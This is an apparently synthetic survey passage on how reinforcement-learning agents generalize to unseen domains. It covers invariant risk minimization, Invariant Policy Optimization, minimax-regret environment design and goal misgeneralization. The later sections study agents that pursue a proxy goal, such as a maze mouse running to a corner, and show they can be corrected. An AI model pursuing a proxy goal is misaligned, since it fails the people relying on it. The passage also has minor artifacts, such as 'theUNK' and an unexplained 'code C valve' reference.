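- The agent must cope with all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables. They expect agents that handle fewer shifts to reveal a less complete model.
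- The decision must not affect the reward by changing the environment. This includes classification but excludes ordinary sequential tasks, although they expect the result to extend to these.
- At least one change in the environment must alter the best policy.
- The set of variables must include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers, as when a variable changes the spread of the reward but never its average.

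It follows that observational data alone cannot always guarantee low regret under interventions. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree 90% of the time. The data look the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If someone forces X to 1, Y equals 1 with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A bet on Y = 1 that gains 1 when right and loses 2 when wrong has an expected value of 0.7 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Whatever the agent does, its regret is at least 0.29 in one of the two cases. To guarantee less, the designer needs experiments or an assumption about which variable causes the other.

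The theorem concerns low regret in every domain, which is a stricter goal than high worst-case reward, so it does not show that a good maximin policy needs a causal model. In Example 1 without X², if D_all contains γ = 1 and γ = −1, a policy that ignores X¹ achieves the best possible worst-case reward, which is 0, but has a regret of 0.56 in both domains.

### Invariant risk minimization and its critics

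Ten features have 1,024 subsets, which a computer can test one by one. Testing subsets of pixels does not work for camera images, because no single pixel is a stable feature. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for such inputs in 2019. In IRM, a neural network turns the input into learned features, and a final classifier predicts the label from them. IRM minimizes the average training loss on the condition that the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. The usual alternative, empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss without that condition.

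*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) illustrates the idea with two clues to a label, based on a test in which the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading hint. The first clue is right 75% of the time in every domain. The second is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains but 10% of the time in the test domain. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) relies on the second clue and gets 90% of the test labels wrong, while invariant risk minimization (IRM) relies on the first and gets 25% wrong.

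The exact condition is hard to enforce, so the practical version of IRM replaces it with a penalty that measures only whether rescaling the final output would reduce the loss in some domain. Kamath and colleagues show that this version can have a higher test loss than ERM. In their example, the first clue is right 90% of the time, and the second is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. The test loss is 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for practical IRM. Adding more training domains does not always fix this. All three predictors choose the same labels in this example and differ only in their confidence, so an agent rewarded only for correct labels would earn the same reward with any of them.

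*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) criticizes even the exact version of IRM. It proves that when inputs are a linear mix of stable features and unstable ones, whose relation to the label varies by domain, IRM finds the ideal predictor only if there are more training domains than unstable features. For example, two unstable features might have average values of 2 and 1 for positive labels in one domain and 1 and 2 in another, with the signs reversed for negative labels. Their sum averages 3 for positive labels in both domains, so IRM can treat it as invariant. A third training domain with averages of 3 and 1 would show that the sum varies, since it would average 4 there. Without such a domain, the predictor fails if an unseen domain reverses both features' relation to the label.

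When the mixing is nonlinear, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses the unstable features everywhere except near the training data. With 100 unstable features, one version matches the ideal predictor on all but about four in a million training examples, so its IRM penalty is almost the same as the ideal predictor's. In a domain far enough from the training data, it behaves like ERM, and if the correlations there are reversed, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well in training, but not that training would necessarily find it.

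Kamath and colleagues reply that this construction relies on training domains that barely overlap, which lets the predictor memorize where each one lies. The criticism is also weaker against Saengkyongam and colleagues' method, which keeps or drops each observed feature whole and so cannot combine features into a deceptive sum. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes an alternative objective and tests it on two versions of the coloured-digit task. In one, its test loss was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the better of two IRM variants, 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for an oracle. In the other, its loss was 0.64, only slightly better than IRM's 0.69, which is the logarithmic loss of a predictor that gives every label a probability of one half.

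### Why methods with good theory lose to ordinary training

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, offer a broader explanation of the disappointing results. They argue that existing methods pursue conditions that would be *sufficient* for success in every domain, such as perfectly invariant features or training domains that cover every combination of stable and unstable factors. Nobody can verify these conditions with only a few training domains, and a method that pursues them may violate the *necessary* conditions that the predictor be optimal in every training domain and that its learned features retain all the information about the stable causes of the label.

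For example, some methods force the learned features to have the same distribution in every domain. If one domain contains mostly cats and another mostly dogs, this erases information about the label and increases the training error. Vuong and colleagues propose subspace representation alignment (SRA), which aligns only examples with similar predicted labels. They also recommend combining several models, since one may retain information that another loses. Their tests on five collections of images give these average accuracies, with and without SWAD, a technique that averages a network's weights over several points in training:

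| Method | Without SWAD | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| IRM | 61.6% | 65.4% |
| IRM that also discards information (IB-IRM) | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Alignment of whole domains (DANN) | 62.6% | 66.8% |
| SRA | 64.6% | 67.9% |

The five individual ERM scores without SWAD average 62.5%, not the reported 63.3%, so ERM's small lead over IB-IRM and DANN in that column may not be real. SRA with SWAD is the best of these methods on all five collections, but without SWAD it trails IRM, IB-IRM and DANN on one. Averaging weights with SWAD improves ERM by more than any of the invariance methods does.

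Vuong and colleagues also varied how strongly they pushed a network to discard information, testing in turn on four domains: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. At the weakest setting, the average accuracy was 88.1% and the lowest was 82.4%, on cartoons. At the strongest, the average fell 12 points to 75.8%, and the lowest fell 38 points to 44.1%, on sketches, where accuracy had been 82.6%. Accuracy on photographs stayed almost the same.

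## Experiments on held-out domains

The accuracies at the end of the previous section came from image classifiers. Researchers test reinforcement learning agents in much the same way. They train an agent in some domains, then measure its reward in held-out domains without further training. Choosing the held-out domains builds in a linking assumption, because the choice determines what changes between training and testing and what stays the same.

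### Invariant Policy Optimization

Sonar and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2020 to test their algorithm, Invariant Policy Optimization (IPO), which applies the idea behind invariant risk minimization to actions. IPO splits a policy into a representation Φ, which turns observations into features, and an action-predictor π, which turns features into actions. The two together form the policy π∘Φ. The algorithm looks for the Φ and π that

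maximize the sum of R^d(π∘Φ) over the training domains d,

on the condition that, given Φ, no other action-predictor earns more than π in any training domain. Nothing in this objective mentions the worst case. Sonar and colleagues expect the condition to leave only features that capture the "causes of successful actions", which should then work in new domains too.

Checking the condition directly would mean solving a separate training problem in every domain for every candidate Φ. IPO avoids this with a game adapted from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020). Each training domain controls its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. With a discrete set of actions, the average covers the scores that the policies give to each action. Training then runs in a loop:

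1. Update Φ to raise the averaged policy's total reward, or leave Φ fixed.
2. Pick one domain and adjust its policy so that the *averaged* policy earns more in that domain, keeping the other policies fixed. Sonar and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for this step.
3. Recompute the average and move on to the next domain.
4. Repeat for many rounds.

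Suppose two buildings give the same sensor reading, and the boiler setting is the average of two numbers, one for each building. If both buildings need a setting of 10, any two numbers that average 10 are stable. If one building needs 10 and the other needs 6, each update pushes one number up or the other down, and the process never settles. The game's stable points, called Nash equilibria, therefore correspond to policies that are optimal in every training domain.

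In most of their tests, Sonar and colleagues fixed Φ as the identity, which passes raw observations through unchanged, because updating it brought no significant benefit. This makes the condition much weaker, since any policy that is optimal in each training domain now satisfies it. A robot with one rule for red keys and another for green keys would qualify as long as both rules work. Training can still find a policy that ignores colour, as Sonar and colleagues argue, but the condition does not require one.

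### A thousand distractors

Their clearest result comes from a linear control problem. The agent must keep a 20-dimensional state close to zero, with a penalty that rises with both the distance from zero and the effort used. It observes 20 numbers that fully reveal the state, plus up to 2,000 "distractors", which are another linear encoding of the same state, chosen at random for each domain. The experiment assumes that the dynamics, the penalty and theUNK first 20 numbers' encoding of the state are the same in every domain, and it draws the test encodings of the distractors in the same way as the training ones.

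Sonar and colleagues compared IPO with ordinary gradient descent on the combined cost and with an "overparameterized" version, which writes the policy as a product of two matrices and tends to rely less on distractors. An oracle that sees the true state has a cost of 32.1. These are the average costs in new domains, where lower is better:

| Training domains | Distractor dimensions | Gradient descent | Overparameterized | IPO with fixed Φ |
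|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 94.7 | 79.1 | 59.4 |

With ten domains and 1,000 distractors, IPO closes about 70% of the gap between gradient descent and the oracle. The standard deviations over ten training runs are 3.9 for gradient descent and 1.1 for IPO, so random variation between runs cannot explain the difference. With 100 distractors, the overparameterized baseline outperforms IPO, including the version that also learns Φ, which has a cost of 38.5.

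The condition itself contributes little here. For each component of the action, a linear policy has 1,020 weights, one per observed number. Matching the oracle in one training domain imposes 20 equations on those weights. Ten domains impose 200, so infinitely many policies are optimal in all ten and still use the distractors. With random encodings, it takes 51 domains to leave only the policy that ignores them. Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for invariant risk minimization is similar in that it requires more training domains than unstable features. With ten domains, IPO's advantage must come from which of the many optimal policies its training tends to find.

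### Grey keys and stiff doors

In the coloured-key task, a robot in a 5 × 5 grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/250 if it reaches the goal after t steps. Sonar and colleagues trained it on 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green ones, and tested it on 50 layouts with grey keys. The simulator encodes red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so grey is as far from the training colours as the encoding allows. The linking assumption is that only colour changes.

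PPO and IPO both averaged 0.94 with the training colours. With grey keys, PPO fell to 0.80 ± 0.12 and IPO to 0.85 ± 0.03, where ± gives the standard deviation over ten training runs. The difference in averages is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The difference in spread is more convincing, and it matters to anyone who can train only once. The averages don't show whether the robots failed more often or reached the goal more slowly. If successful attempts took as long as they did with the training colours, IPO failed in about 10% of the layouts and PPO in about 15%.

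In the remaining test, a simulated robot with a hook has to open doors. The 32 training doors had hinge friction of 0 or 0.1, while the test doors had friction between 1.1 and 1.5. At a friction of 1.1, PPO opened 96.6% of the doors and IPO opened 99.0%. At 1.5, PPO opened 78.2% ± 13.7 and IPO opened 81.0% ± 12.6 over five training runs. The 2.8-point gap at 1.5 is about a third of its standard error.

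The two methods differed more in technique than in score. IPO learned to hook the handle in all five runs, but PPO did so in only one. In three runs PPO used the outside of the hook, which works on loose doors but is less reliable on stiff ones, and in the last it mixed the two techniques. The test does not fully fit IPO's assumption that the best actions stay the same across domains, since a stiffer door needs a harder pull. Both methods' scores fell by about 18 points as friction rose from 1.1 to 1.5.

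Sonar and colleagues trained IPO at half the learning rate of its baselines in all three experiments and report no baseline at the lower rate, so some of the improvement could come from slower learning.

The IPO researchers also picked the held-out domains themselves, and each domain differs from training in one factor they knew in advance. They tested one new key colour out of at least four that the simulator allows. No experiment measures the minimum over a large D_all. The door results put an upper limit of about 81% on IPO's worst-case success rate for any D_all that includes doors with friction 1.5, but they give no lower limit. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) criticizes IPO and a related approach for lacking theoretical guarantees.

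### One training domain and known equations

IPO needs several training domains to compare. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses only one, but requires a stronger linking assumption. It describes each domain by a context c, a list of parameters such as mass or gravity, and assumes that the dynamics and rewards change smoothly with c. The agent sees the value of c and, during training, also receives derivatives that give the effect of a small change in c on the next state and reward. An engineer who has the equations of motion can often supply these derivatives.

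The method, context sample enhancement (CSE), turns each recorded step in the training context into an artificial step for a nearby context that differs by Δc:

- next state = s′ + (∂s′/∂c) × Δc
- reward = r + (∂r/∂c) × Δc + (∂r/∂s′) × (∂s′/∂c) × Δc

Suppose a cart's speed equals the push divided by its mass, so a push of 1 gives a cart of mass 1 a speed of 1. With the same push, the derivative of speed with respect to mass is −1 at mass 1. Linear extrapolation from that point predicts a speed of 0.9 for a mass of 1.1, close to the true 0.909. For a mass of 2, it predicts a speed of 0, but the true speed is 0.5.

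Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in a fixed policy's estimated long-run reward is at most a constant times the square of the distance between contexts, provided that the functions are smooth enough and later rewards are discounted enough. If this error is below δ for every policy considered, a policy within ε of the best under the approximation is within 2δ + 2ε of the best in reality. The same bound holds for every context in the set, so it also limits regret in unseen domains, much as the simulation lemma does.

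Chapman and colleagues tested CSE by creating artificial contexts at a distance of 0.1 from the training context. They compared it with plain training and with local domain randomization, which collects real data from contexts at the same distance. CSE usually matched domain randomization and beat plain training. For example, a simulated cheetah trained with CSE to run at speed 2 did nearly as well with goal speeds between 0 and 2, while one given plain training got worse.

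Far from the training context, the ranking sometimes reversed. Plain training did best for the cheetah at goal speeds above 2.6 and for a pendulum trained at mass 1 and tested at masses above about 1.6. It also beat both alternatives when gravity changed in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Chapman and colleagues note that these gravity values lie far outside the range of 0.1 used in training. The linear approximation is probably not the main cause, because domain randomization used exact data and also did worse than plain training in the same contexts. Training on a narrow band around one context apparently doesn't prepare an agent for distant ones, and can even hurt its performance there.

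None of these tests includes an abrupt change in the dynamics, such as a reversed valve, that would make a derivative in the training domain useless. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) addresses this kind of change with its Actuator Inversion Benchmark, but does not measure worst-case reward. It follows what it calls a standard protocol, which samples 20 contexts for each test set, runs the agent ten times in each, and averages within the set. It then reports interquartile means, which discard the lowest and highest quarters of the scores.

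### Longer journeys with the same rules

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) keeps the dynamics, rewards and observations fixed and varies only how far the agent starts from its goal. In its main example, which resembles the children's game "hot and cold", the agent moves on an infinite grid without seeing its position. After each move, it learns only whether it got closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). It starts within three steps of the goal in training and up to 50 steps away in testing.

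The linking assumption is that a distant start leads to the same situations as a near one once the agent has discarded irrelevant details. Here, the agent keeps only its last k moves and observations. Mustakim and Lehnert listed every history of length k that can occur from the training starts, counted how often each action was best for each history, and stored the counts in a table. The agent uses this table instead of learning by trial and error, and it moves at random when it meets a history that is not in the table.

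A memory of four steps worked much better than one or two, because a very short history doesn't reveal the direction of the goal. Memories longer than four steps made the agent worse. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible histories by up to eight (four moves times two observations), so histories from a distant start are increasingly likely to be missing from the table. The agent made more mistakes when it started farther from the goal, but not more relative to the length of the journey. Even near the goal it made about two mistakes, because it had to try two directions before it knew where to go.

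In another example, an agent on a line sees at its first step an arrow pointing toward the goal, and sees nothing useful afterward. An agent that remembers only the arrow can solve the task from any distance, but one that conditions on its whole history soon does no better than moving at random, because it never saw histories of five or ten steps in training.

Mustakim and Lehnert also describe a case where the good memory fails. If every training start shows a right arrow, the agent cannot learn what a left arrow means and would fail when tested on left arrows. The left arrow corresponds to the code C valve.

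Mustakim and Lehnert's theorem bounds the loss in testing by the error from discarding details plus the error from differences between training and testing that remain after the agent discards those details. More training data cannot remove real differences that remain. To evaluate the bound, a designer would have to know how often the agent visits each situation in the test task, which is unknown before deployment. Mustakim and Lehnert supplied the abstraction themselves and left learning one to future research.

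### Between four corners

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, assume that the rewards and transition probabilities of every domain are weighted sums of known features, and that only the weights differ. Their method builds on successor features, which predict how much of each reward feature a policy will collect. For example, if a policy takes five steps on average and reaches a treasure with reward 1 with probability 0.9, its expected reward is 0.8 when each step has reward −0.02 and −0.1 when each step has reward −0.2. The agent can calculate both values without running the policy again. Robust successor features (RSF) extend this calculation to changes in the dynamics, but for a policy from another domain the result is exact only for the first transition.

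Nikulski and colleagues tested RSF on a 3 × 4 grid with one good and one bad exit. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability p and otherwise slips sideways, and every step carries a fixed penalty. They trained the agent in four domains, combining p = 0.65 or 0.95 with a step penalty of 0.02 or 0.2, then tested it on 620 combinations of p and step penalty, giving it the true parameters each time. On average, RSF chose the optimal action in 93.6% of the states, compared with 86.7% for a baseline trained on the same domains without a representation of the dynamics.

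The four training domains are the corners of a rectangle, and 589 of the 620 test combinations lie inside it or on its edge, including the four corners. The linear assumption also holds exactly. For example, at p = 0.8, every transition probability is halfway between its values at 0.65 and 0.95. The experiment therefore shows that RSF can interpolate between known domains when the test domain's position among them is known.

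Even in the grid, good results at the corners do not guarantee good results in between. Suppose a task has two moves, each of which slips independently with probability p, and the reward is 1 if both succeed or both slip, and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected reward is 1 at p = 0 and at p = 1, but only 0.5 at p = 0.5. In Albuquerque and colleagues' mixtures, each building comes whole from one training domain, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards in those domains. In the grid, each step has its own chance of slipping, so the expected reward need not be a weighted average of the rewards at the corners.

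Nikulski and colleagues prove a bound on the loss in a new domain, but it is too loose to help in this experiment. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the four corners as reference tasks, the bound's term for differences in dynamics at p = 0.8 is at least 27 times the largest loss possible given the range of rewards.

Nikulski and colleagues come closest to testing RSF outside its training assumptions with two reduced versions, each trained with variation in only one factor. The version trained only at p = 0.8 predicted rewards well for p between 0.78 and 0.82 and much less well elsewhere, and its actions were optimal in 86.8% of states. The version trained with a single step cost had the largest prediction errors of all, yet chose the optimal action in 91.3% of states, because inaccurate predictions can still rank the actions correctly. Both versions trained in two domains instead of four,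 which may account for part of the drop in performance. Neither tests dynamics that are not linear in the features, and Nikulski and colleagues acknowledge that linearity may fail for complex tasks such as robot control.

All these accuracies are averages over states and domains. A wrong move next to the bad exit lowers them as much as a harmless detour does, so they do not measure worst-case reward.

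### Comparisons by other researchers

Each method's developers also designed the tests described above. *Active Reinforcement Learning over MDPs* (2021) offers a more independent check on IPO, because it uses IPO as a baseline for its own method. After training on 400 task instances, PPO with IPO scored an average of 0.652, compared with 0.617 for PPO with dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and 0.614 for PPO with a penalty on large weights. This mildly supports IPO, but the comparison omits plain PPO, so it doesn't show how much IPO adds to ordinary training.

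*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) compared plain training, using the standard algorithm soft actor-critic, with two methods based on invariant prediction in a task where a cart has to swing up a pole. With only two training environments, plain training failed to generalize even when the agent saw the true state without noise. However, one of the invariance methods was the paper's own, and the paper says that the approach has not solved the general problem. It also identifies a difficulty that classifiers do not have. Early in training, the policy may visit different states in different environments, which makes it harder to tell a stable relation from one that only reflects where the agent has been.

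Related methods learn a distance between observations that is small when the observations lead to similar rewards and futures, so that irrelevant details don't affect it. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compare five of these methods in environments with distracting noise. They note that earlier evaluations looked mainly at final reward, which leaves the source of any improvement unclear, and they add a test that isolates the effect of the learned distance. But distracting noise is easier to handle than new dynamics. *Before We Adapt* (2026) notes that nobody has directly studied how one recent method of this type performs without further training when the context changes.

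No one seems to have run a broad independent comparison in reinforcement learning of several invariance methods against well-tuned plain training on the same held-out domains. The previous section's results give reason for caution, because invariance methods mostly failed to beat plain training on images and on Saengkyongam and colleagues' original warfarin data.

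## Experiments that train against the worst case

In the experiments described so far, the agent trained in a few domains and was then tested in others. A designer with a flexible simulator can instead let the agent train in any domain the simulator can produce. If D_all contains no other domains, the two-world proof no longer applies, because training can reveal everything the agent needs. But there are too many domains to try. A 13 × 13 maze, for example, has more than 10^50 possible wall layouts.

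A common approach is to let a second program, the adversary, choose the agent's training domains. Researchers in this area use the word *level* for one setting of the simulator, such as a maze layout with a starting point and a goal. They define the worst case over single levels, so each level is a domain with only one environment.

### One unsolvable maze

The most direct adversary follows Wald's maximin rule and picks the levels where the agent earns the least reward. The agent trains on those levels, the adversary picks new ones, and the two steps repeat. If each ends up with its best response to the other, the agent has the highest worst-case reward that any policy can achieve.

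Training against the worst case fails if one of the levels is unsolvable, because the hardest level limits every policy's worst-case reward. If rewards are never negative and one maze has no path to the goal, the maximin rule ranks a policy that solves all the other mazes no higher than one that never moves.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version. Let v be the most that any policy can earn in the hardest levels. A policy can be optimal under the maximin rule even if, in every other level, it earns only the lowest available reward that is at least v (Theorem 4). If v is 0.2, for example, the policy may earn only 0.2 in a level where 1 is possible.

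The theorem shows only that the maximin rule permits such policies. To see what training produces, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. Their adversary stored the mazes where the mouse had earned the least. For most of the training mixes they tried, about 80% of the stored mazes had no path to the cheese, compared with about 18% of mazes from the ordinary generator. The trained policies failed even on ordinary mazes.

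The researchers suspect that the main cause was a lack of feedback, since an agent that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. This can also happen in solvable mazes, because an agent early in training earns 0 in a maze that is too hard for it. The adversary cannot distinguish that 0 from the 0 of an unsolvable maze.

If a failed attempt earns less than not trying, the maximin rule favours giving up. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two policies and two levels. One policy earns 0 in both levels. The other earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second, where success is impossible. The maximin rule selects the first policy, because its minimum reward is higher by 1.

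### Minimizing the largest regret

In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret instead. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy for the same level, so an unsolvable level adds none. The following example uses invented numbers for three buildings, one of which has a broken boiler.

| | Building 1 | Building 2 | Broken boiler | Minimum reward | Largest regret |
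|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | | |
| Policy P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Policy Q | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Heating always off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

All three policies have the same minimum, but P clearly has the smallest maximum regret.

If a policy's regret is at most r in every level, its worst-case reward is within r of the best achievable, because no policy can earn more in a level than that level's best policy. But minimizing the largest regret and maximizing the worst-case reward can still select different policies. Suppose the best possible rewards in two levels are 1 and 0.6. One policy earns 0.55 in both, and another earns 0.95 in the first and 0.45 in the second. The first policy has the higher minimum reward, but its largest regret is 0.45, compared with 0.15 for the second. A hospital that requires a reward of at least 0.50 in every level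 needs the first policy, although minimax regret selects the second.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, minimax regret selects such a policy, provided the gap between the rewards for success and failure is larger than the range of rewards within either. For example, suppose success always earns between 75 and 100 and failure earns between −1 and 0. A policy that succeeds in every solvable level has a regret of at most 25 in any level. A policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret of at least 75 there, so minimax regret cannot select it.

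The theorem is about expected reward, so an agent that can randomize can still fail on some runs. In another of Dennis and colleagues' examples, one policy earns 75 in each of five levels. Five other policies each earn 0 in a different level and 100 in the other four. Choosing one of these five at random earns 80 on average in every level, a regret of 20, while the first policy has a regret of 25. Under minimax regret, the random choice is therefore better, although it fails on one run in five.

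To apply the rule, an adversary has to know the best possible reward in each level. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent in a method called PAIRED:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The main agent and the second agent each attempt it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the second agent's best reward minus the main agent's average reward.
4. The adversary and the second agent train to increase this number, and the main agent trains to reduce it.

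In an unsolvable maze both agents earn 0, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. If faster solutions earn more, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the main agent cannot. The mazes therefore start easy and become harder as the main agent improves. Dennis and colleagues prove that the main agent follows a minimax regret policy if it responds as well as possible to the adversary and the second agent, and those two, acting together, respond as well as possible to it, but training is not guaranteed to reach that point.

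On two difficult hand-designed mazes, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained with a maximin adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes never succeeded in either. In another test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the maximin adversary could push with the robot's full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible. The maze results favour training with regret over maximin or random training, but an 18% success rate on one maze is still far from good worst-case performance.

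### Two goals that coincide in training

Regret can also address a failure called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose an agent is trained to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly every one. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn almost the same reward in training. An agent that learned the second goal will run efficiently to an empty corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

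Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the intended goal the true goal and the other one the proxy goal. A level distinguishes the two if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than a stated amount, C, below the best possible. In the remaining levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training there cannot correct a policy for pursuing the proxy goal.

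Their Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a fraction α of training levels are revealing, and that training stops within ε of the best average reward. If α is at most ε, a policy that always pursues the proxy goal can meet this standard, because it loses at most 1 on each revealing level and so at most α on average. In deployment, where a fraction β of levels are revealing, its average loss is more than β × C. With α and ε both at 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

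Theorem 2 gives the corresponding guarantee for regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average reward is within ε of the best for *any* mix of levels from the specified set. In the theorem's setting, the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could have zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, however rare the level was in training. Its worst-case reward is therefore also within ε of the best possible. If the adversary finds levels whose regret is only within δ of the largest, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ.

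In two of the three tasks, the mouse looks for cheese. The proxy is the top-left corner in one and a dish that usually holds the cheese in the other. In the third task, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and the proxy is to collect keys for their own sake. The researchers compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay stores randomly generated levels with high estimated regret and trains only on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited levels if their estimated regret is high.

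With ordinary training, the agent pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of the training levels were revealing. In the dish task, the threshold was about 1%. All the regret-based methods worked in the corner task with 1% revealing levels, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL did best when the researchers supplied the exact best reward for each level, and was then robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one revealing level in 100,000. The adversary had selected the rare revealing levels for training far more often than chance would have.

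Further checks also suggest that the agents had learned the wrong goal. The ordinary agents did well in levels where the goals coincided. In revealing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so they could still navigate. Longer training helped a little in the dish task, but with very few revealing levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did worse than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

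The threshold in the dish task partly reflects how the researchers encoded the agent's input. They encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to encourage the agent to follow the dish. When they encoded each once, even ordinary training was fairly robust.

These results are averages over 256 test levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested policies in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Policies trained with more advanced methods handled more positions, but some policies still had isolated "blind spots" where they failed. So training against the worst case did not always produce a policy that performed well in the worst case.

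### Levels the adversary cannot reach

Theorem 2 covers only the levels in the specified set. If every building in the simulator has valves with code A or B, an adversary that maximizes regret will find the hardest combinations of A and B but never a code C valve. The linking assumption is that the simulator can produce every level the agent will meet, with the correct reward in each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the assumption about rewards explicitly and note that designers may misspecify rewards in the unusual levels that matter.

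Their experiments with no revealing levels in the training mix show that these methods depend heavily on which levels the simulator supplies. Level replay can only repeat levels that the generator has already produced, so it had no revealing levels to replay. The main version of ACCEL also failed, because its edits changed the walls and the mouse's starting point but never separated the cheese from the corner.

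The researchers then allowed one edit in each sequence to move the cheese to a random position. The adversary then filled its store with revealing levels even when the original mix had none, and the agents learned the true goal. This worked with both estimated and exact regret. The adversary needed no information about the proxy goal, but the researchers had to supply an edit that moved the cheese, and so included the cheese's position among the things that might vary.

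In one experiment, the revealing levels placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner, while the tests placed it anywhere. Regret-based training prevented the wrong goal in some of these cases, but ordinary training did badly for every size of region. Theorem 2 does not guarantee good performance outside the region when training stays inside it.

### Estimating the best possible reward

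Computing exact regret requires knowing the best policy for every level, and finding that policy is often as hard as the original problem. A common estimate uses the highest reward the agent has ever earned in the level, minus its current average. This estimate can miss the levels that matter most. If a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one, one chest counts as the best possible result. An agent that reliably opens one chest then appears to have no regret, although it leaves two closed.

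Abdel Sadek and colleagues found this problem in the key task, where the revealing levels had few chests and the agent therefore rarely earned a high reward by chance. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used estimated regret, but it was the most robust method when it used exact regret. This suggests that the poor result came from the estimate rather than the objective.

More recent work changes the score the adversary uses. According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), earlier research found that two common estimates of regret correlate poorly with *learnability*, defined as p(1 − p) for a success rate p. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. It does not target the worst case, though it is a sensible way to choose levels for practice. In a solvable level with a success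 rate of 5%, regret is 0.95 but learnability is only about 0.05. In one with a success rate of 50%, regret is 0.5 and learnability is 0.25. An adversary that uses learnability therefore chooses the second level, although the agent does much worse in the first.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that common regret estimates favour levels with high success rates and so make training too easy. It proposes an estimate that finds harder levels but gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This excludes unsolvable levels, but also solvable ones that the agent has yet to solve. Those solvable levels have the highest regret, so an adversary using this rule cannot guarantee minimax regret unless something else leads the agent to a first success on them.

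### Regret that no policy can remove

Even exact regret can be a misleading signal for the adversary if the agent cannot tell which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of the earlier left-or-right choice, set in two T-shaped mazes that look the same to the agent. The correct arm earns 1 and the wrong arm earns −1, so guessing earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 in each maze.

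The simulator also contains ordinary mazes, where the agent can see enough to find the goal and earns 0.9 for reaching it, so its regret there is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, where the agent's regret is 1 and it has nothing left to learn. A policy that guesses in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze still satisfies minimax regret, because no policy can get its largest regret below 1. This policy is also tied under maximin with one that guesses in the T-mazes and solves the ordinary mazes, because both have a minimum reward of 0.

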